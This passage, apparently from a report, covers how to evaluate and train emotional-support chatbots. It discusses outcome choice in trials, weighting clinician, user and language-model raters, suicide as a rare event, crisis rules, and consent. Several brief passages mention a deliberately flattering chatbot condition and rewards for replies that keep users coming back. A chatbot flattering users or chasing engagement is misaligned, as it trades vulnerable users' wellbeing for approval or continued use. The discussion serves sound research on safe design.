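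Smaller trials from 2026 mostly compare a chatbot with no chatbot. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, gave some of 254 people a single session with a chatbot for breakup distress and the rest only a survey. The chatbot reduced distress, and a smaller advantage remained after a month. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of an app for American students, acknowledges that without an active comparison some effects may have come from general engagement with the app. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, included an active comparison by testing a therapy chatbot against ChatGPT as well as an assessment-only group. But with 185 people in three groups, the trial could detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, far larger than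 one would expect from a change of raters.

### Which outcomes, and over what period

Whether a chatbot appears to help users in these trials can depend on which outcome researchers measure. In the MIT and OpenAI experiment, people assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. A developer who looked only at loneliness would discourage personal conversations, even though the results on dependence would be a reason to encourage them.

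Results are uneven even for symptoms, the most established outcome. The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies but had no detectable effect on anxiety across eight. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites another meta-analysis in which AI agents reduced symptoms without significantly improving overall wellbeing.

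Many users of a general chatbot also have few symptoms that could improve. Lambert reports that people outside treatment average 45 points on the OQ-45 and outpatients 81, and that a score of 63 or below counts as normal functioning. The user who has stopped seeing friends might score 50 and have little room to improve on a measure designed for patients. Loneliness, daily functioning and satisfaction with relationships are probably better outcomes for such users.

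Reliance and help-seeking are harder to interpret. A user who talks to the chatbot every night may be avoiding people or may have nobody else. More visits to a therapist are a good sign for someone with untreated depression but an unnecessary expense for someone having a bad week. A developer can still measure both, but should decide before the trial which changes would count as good for which users, because otherwise it could present almost any result as a success.

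How long to follow users depends on the outcome. A month is enough for novelty to fade and for a change to show on the PHQ-9. Friendships take longer to lose or rebuild, so a developer who cares about them should follow users for at least three to six months, which few have done. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* also cites a meta-analysis of 32 trials that found short-term effects on depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks, so they could easily have missed a lasting benefit.

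The choice of outcome partly determines which raters look good. Clinicians may do well if the outcome is symptoms, because their training focuses on symptoms, while users may do well if it is feeling less alone. A company that chose continued use would favour raters who reward replies that bring people back. So it makes sense for users, people with lived experience and clinicians to agree on the outcomes together, and for the developer to publish the choice before anyone sees the data. They could choose one main outcome and set limits for the rest, for example that a chatbot must reduce loneliness without raising depression by more than 0.1 standard deviations. The study would then need enough people to rule out a rise of that size, which is about as many as it would need to detect one.

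### Choosing and weighting raters

Suppose a study of logged conversations finds that clinicians' ratings correlate 0.17 with users' improvement, a language model's 0.15, and users' own 0.10. A developer who could afford only two groups might pick the clinicians and the language model. But, as with ratings of therapy sessions, a group that agrees less with the others can add more. If two groups' ratings have correlations r₁ and r₂ with improvement, and ρ with each other, the best weights are proportional to

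r₁ − ρ·r₂ and r₂ − ρ·r₁

If the language model's ratings correlate 0.8 with the clinicians', the clinicians' ratings should get more than three times the model's weight, and the combination correlates 0.172 with improvement, hardly better than the clinicians' ratings alone. If users' ratings correlate only 0.1 with the clinicians', the clinicians' ratings should get about twice the users' weight, and the combination correlates 0.19 with improvement. Adding users' ratings therefore helps more than adding the language model's, even though users are the least accurate group. In training, the developer would put the rewards from the groups' separate reward models on a common scale and then apply these weights.

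The same method can select individual raters, but chance is more likely to mislead the developer. If 20 clinicians each rate the conversations of 270 different users, and every clinician's ratings have a true correlation of 0.10 with improvement, the highest measured correlation will be about 0.21 by chance. The developer should therefore choose raters on one set of users and check them on another, and adjust each rater's estimate toward the group average when data are scarce. With only a few dozen users per rater, the developer should give raters nearly equal weight.

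Weights from logged conversations also have the same weakness as the surrogate in the flattery example. They are worth using to decide which chatbots to build. A randomised trial can then compare the chatbot trained on weighted labels with one trained on equal weights. If the weighted version does no better, the simpler method of equal weighting is good enough.

### Suicide and other rare events

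These checks don't work for suicide. If 20 in 100,000 users die by suicide in a year, a trial would need to follow about 235,000 users per group for a year to detect a chatbot that halved the rate. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 1.8 million per group. The largest developers have that many users, but no developer should use suicide as a training signal, because the model could improve only after people had died.

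Less severe events are more common but still rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In a trial with 1,570 people per group, that is about two people per group in a given week. OpenAI also notes that any detector that finds most of these conversations will flag some harmless ones, so small changes to the detector can alter the count more than a real change in users would.

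Crisis behaviour therefore has to be based on rules that clinicians and others agree in advance, like those in VERA-MH. OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. Its automated graders found that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 such conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. These figures measure compliance, and it is still an assumption, though a reasonable one, that compliance saves lives. In training, a reply that breaks a crisis rule should rank below one that follows the rule, even if the first reply is warmer or its raters have predicted depression scores well.

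Indirect measures can test parts of that assumption. A developer could ask users who saw a crisis message whether they contacted anyone, or compare two wordings of the message to see which leads more people to call. It should be careful with measures that improve when users go silent. If fewer people mention suicide after an update, users may feel better, or they may have learned that mentioning it brings a standard reply they dislike.

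Trials also need to protect their participants. Luettgau and colleagues trained a classifier on professionals' ratings of harmful advice and used it to check every reply before the participant saw it. Only 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful, but without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. A trial with such a filter tests a safer product than the unfiltered chatbot, so its results apply only to versions that keep the filter.

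### Consent and privacy

Linking users' conversations with a chatbot to their depression scores creates a sensitive record. Users don't consent to this just by chatting, so a developer should ask separately for permission to follow them up, to show their conversations to human raters, and to train on those conversations. Someone might be willing to answer a questionnaire but not want a stranger to read about their marriage. The friends and partners mentioned in these conversations haven't consented either, which is a reason to remove names and other identifying details before raters see the text.

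Raters also need context, but sharing it conflicts with users' privacy. A clinician who sees only the message about friends would miss an earlier mention of pressure to drink. A language model could write a short summary for the user to read and edit. This might preserve the relevant facts with fewer identifying details, but it could also introduce errors.

Telling participants everything can also spoil a trial, because people who know they have the flattering chatbot will rate it differently. Akbulut and colleagues presented their intake survey as an eligibility check, then had the chatbot use one group's answers. After the trial, they told all participants which group they had been in and why, and let them have their answers and chat logs permanently deleted. In a two-day pilot, they had also found that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they changed its instructions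 before the main trial. A developer that trains on conversations should offer deletion before training begins, since deleting a log afterwards does not remove what the model learned from it.

Finally, somebody has to be responsible for acting on what the logs contain. A clinician who rates a conversation three weeks later may find a suicide plan too late to help. Detection and referral therefore have to happen during the chat, and the consent form should explain who, if anyone, will be monitoring it.
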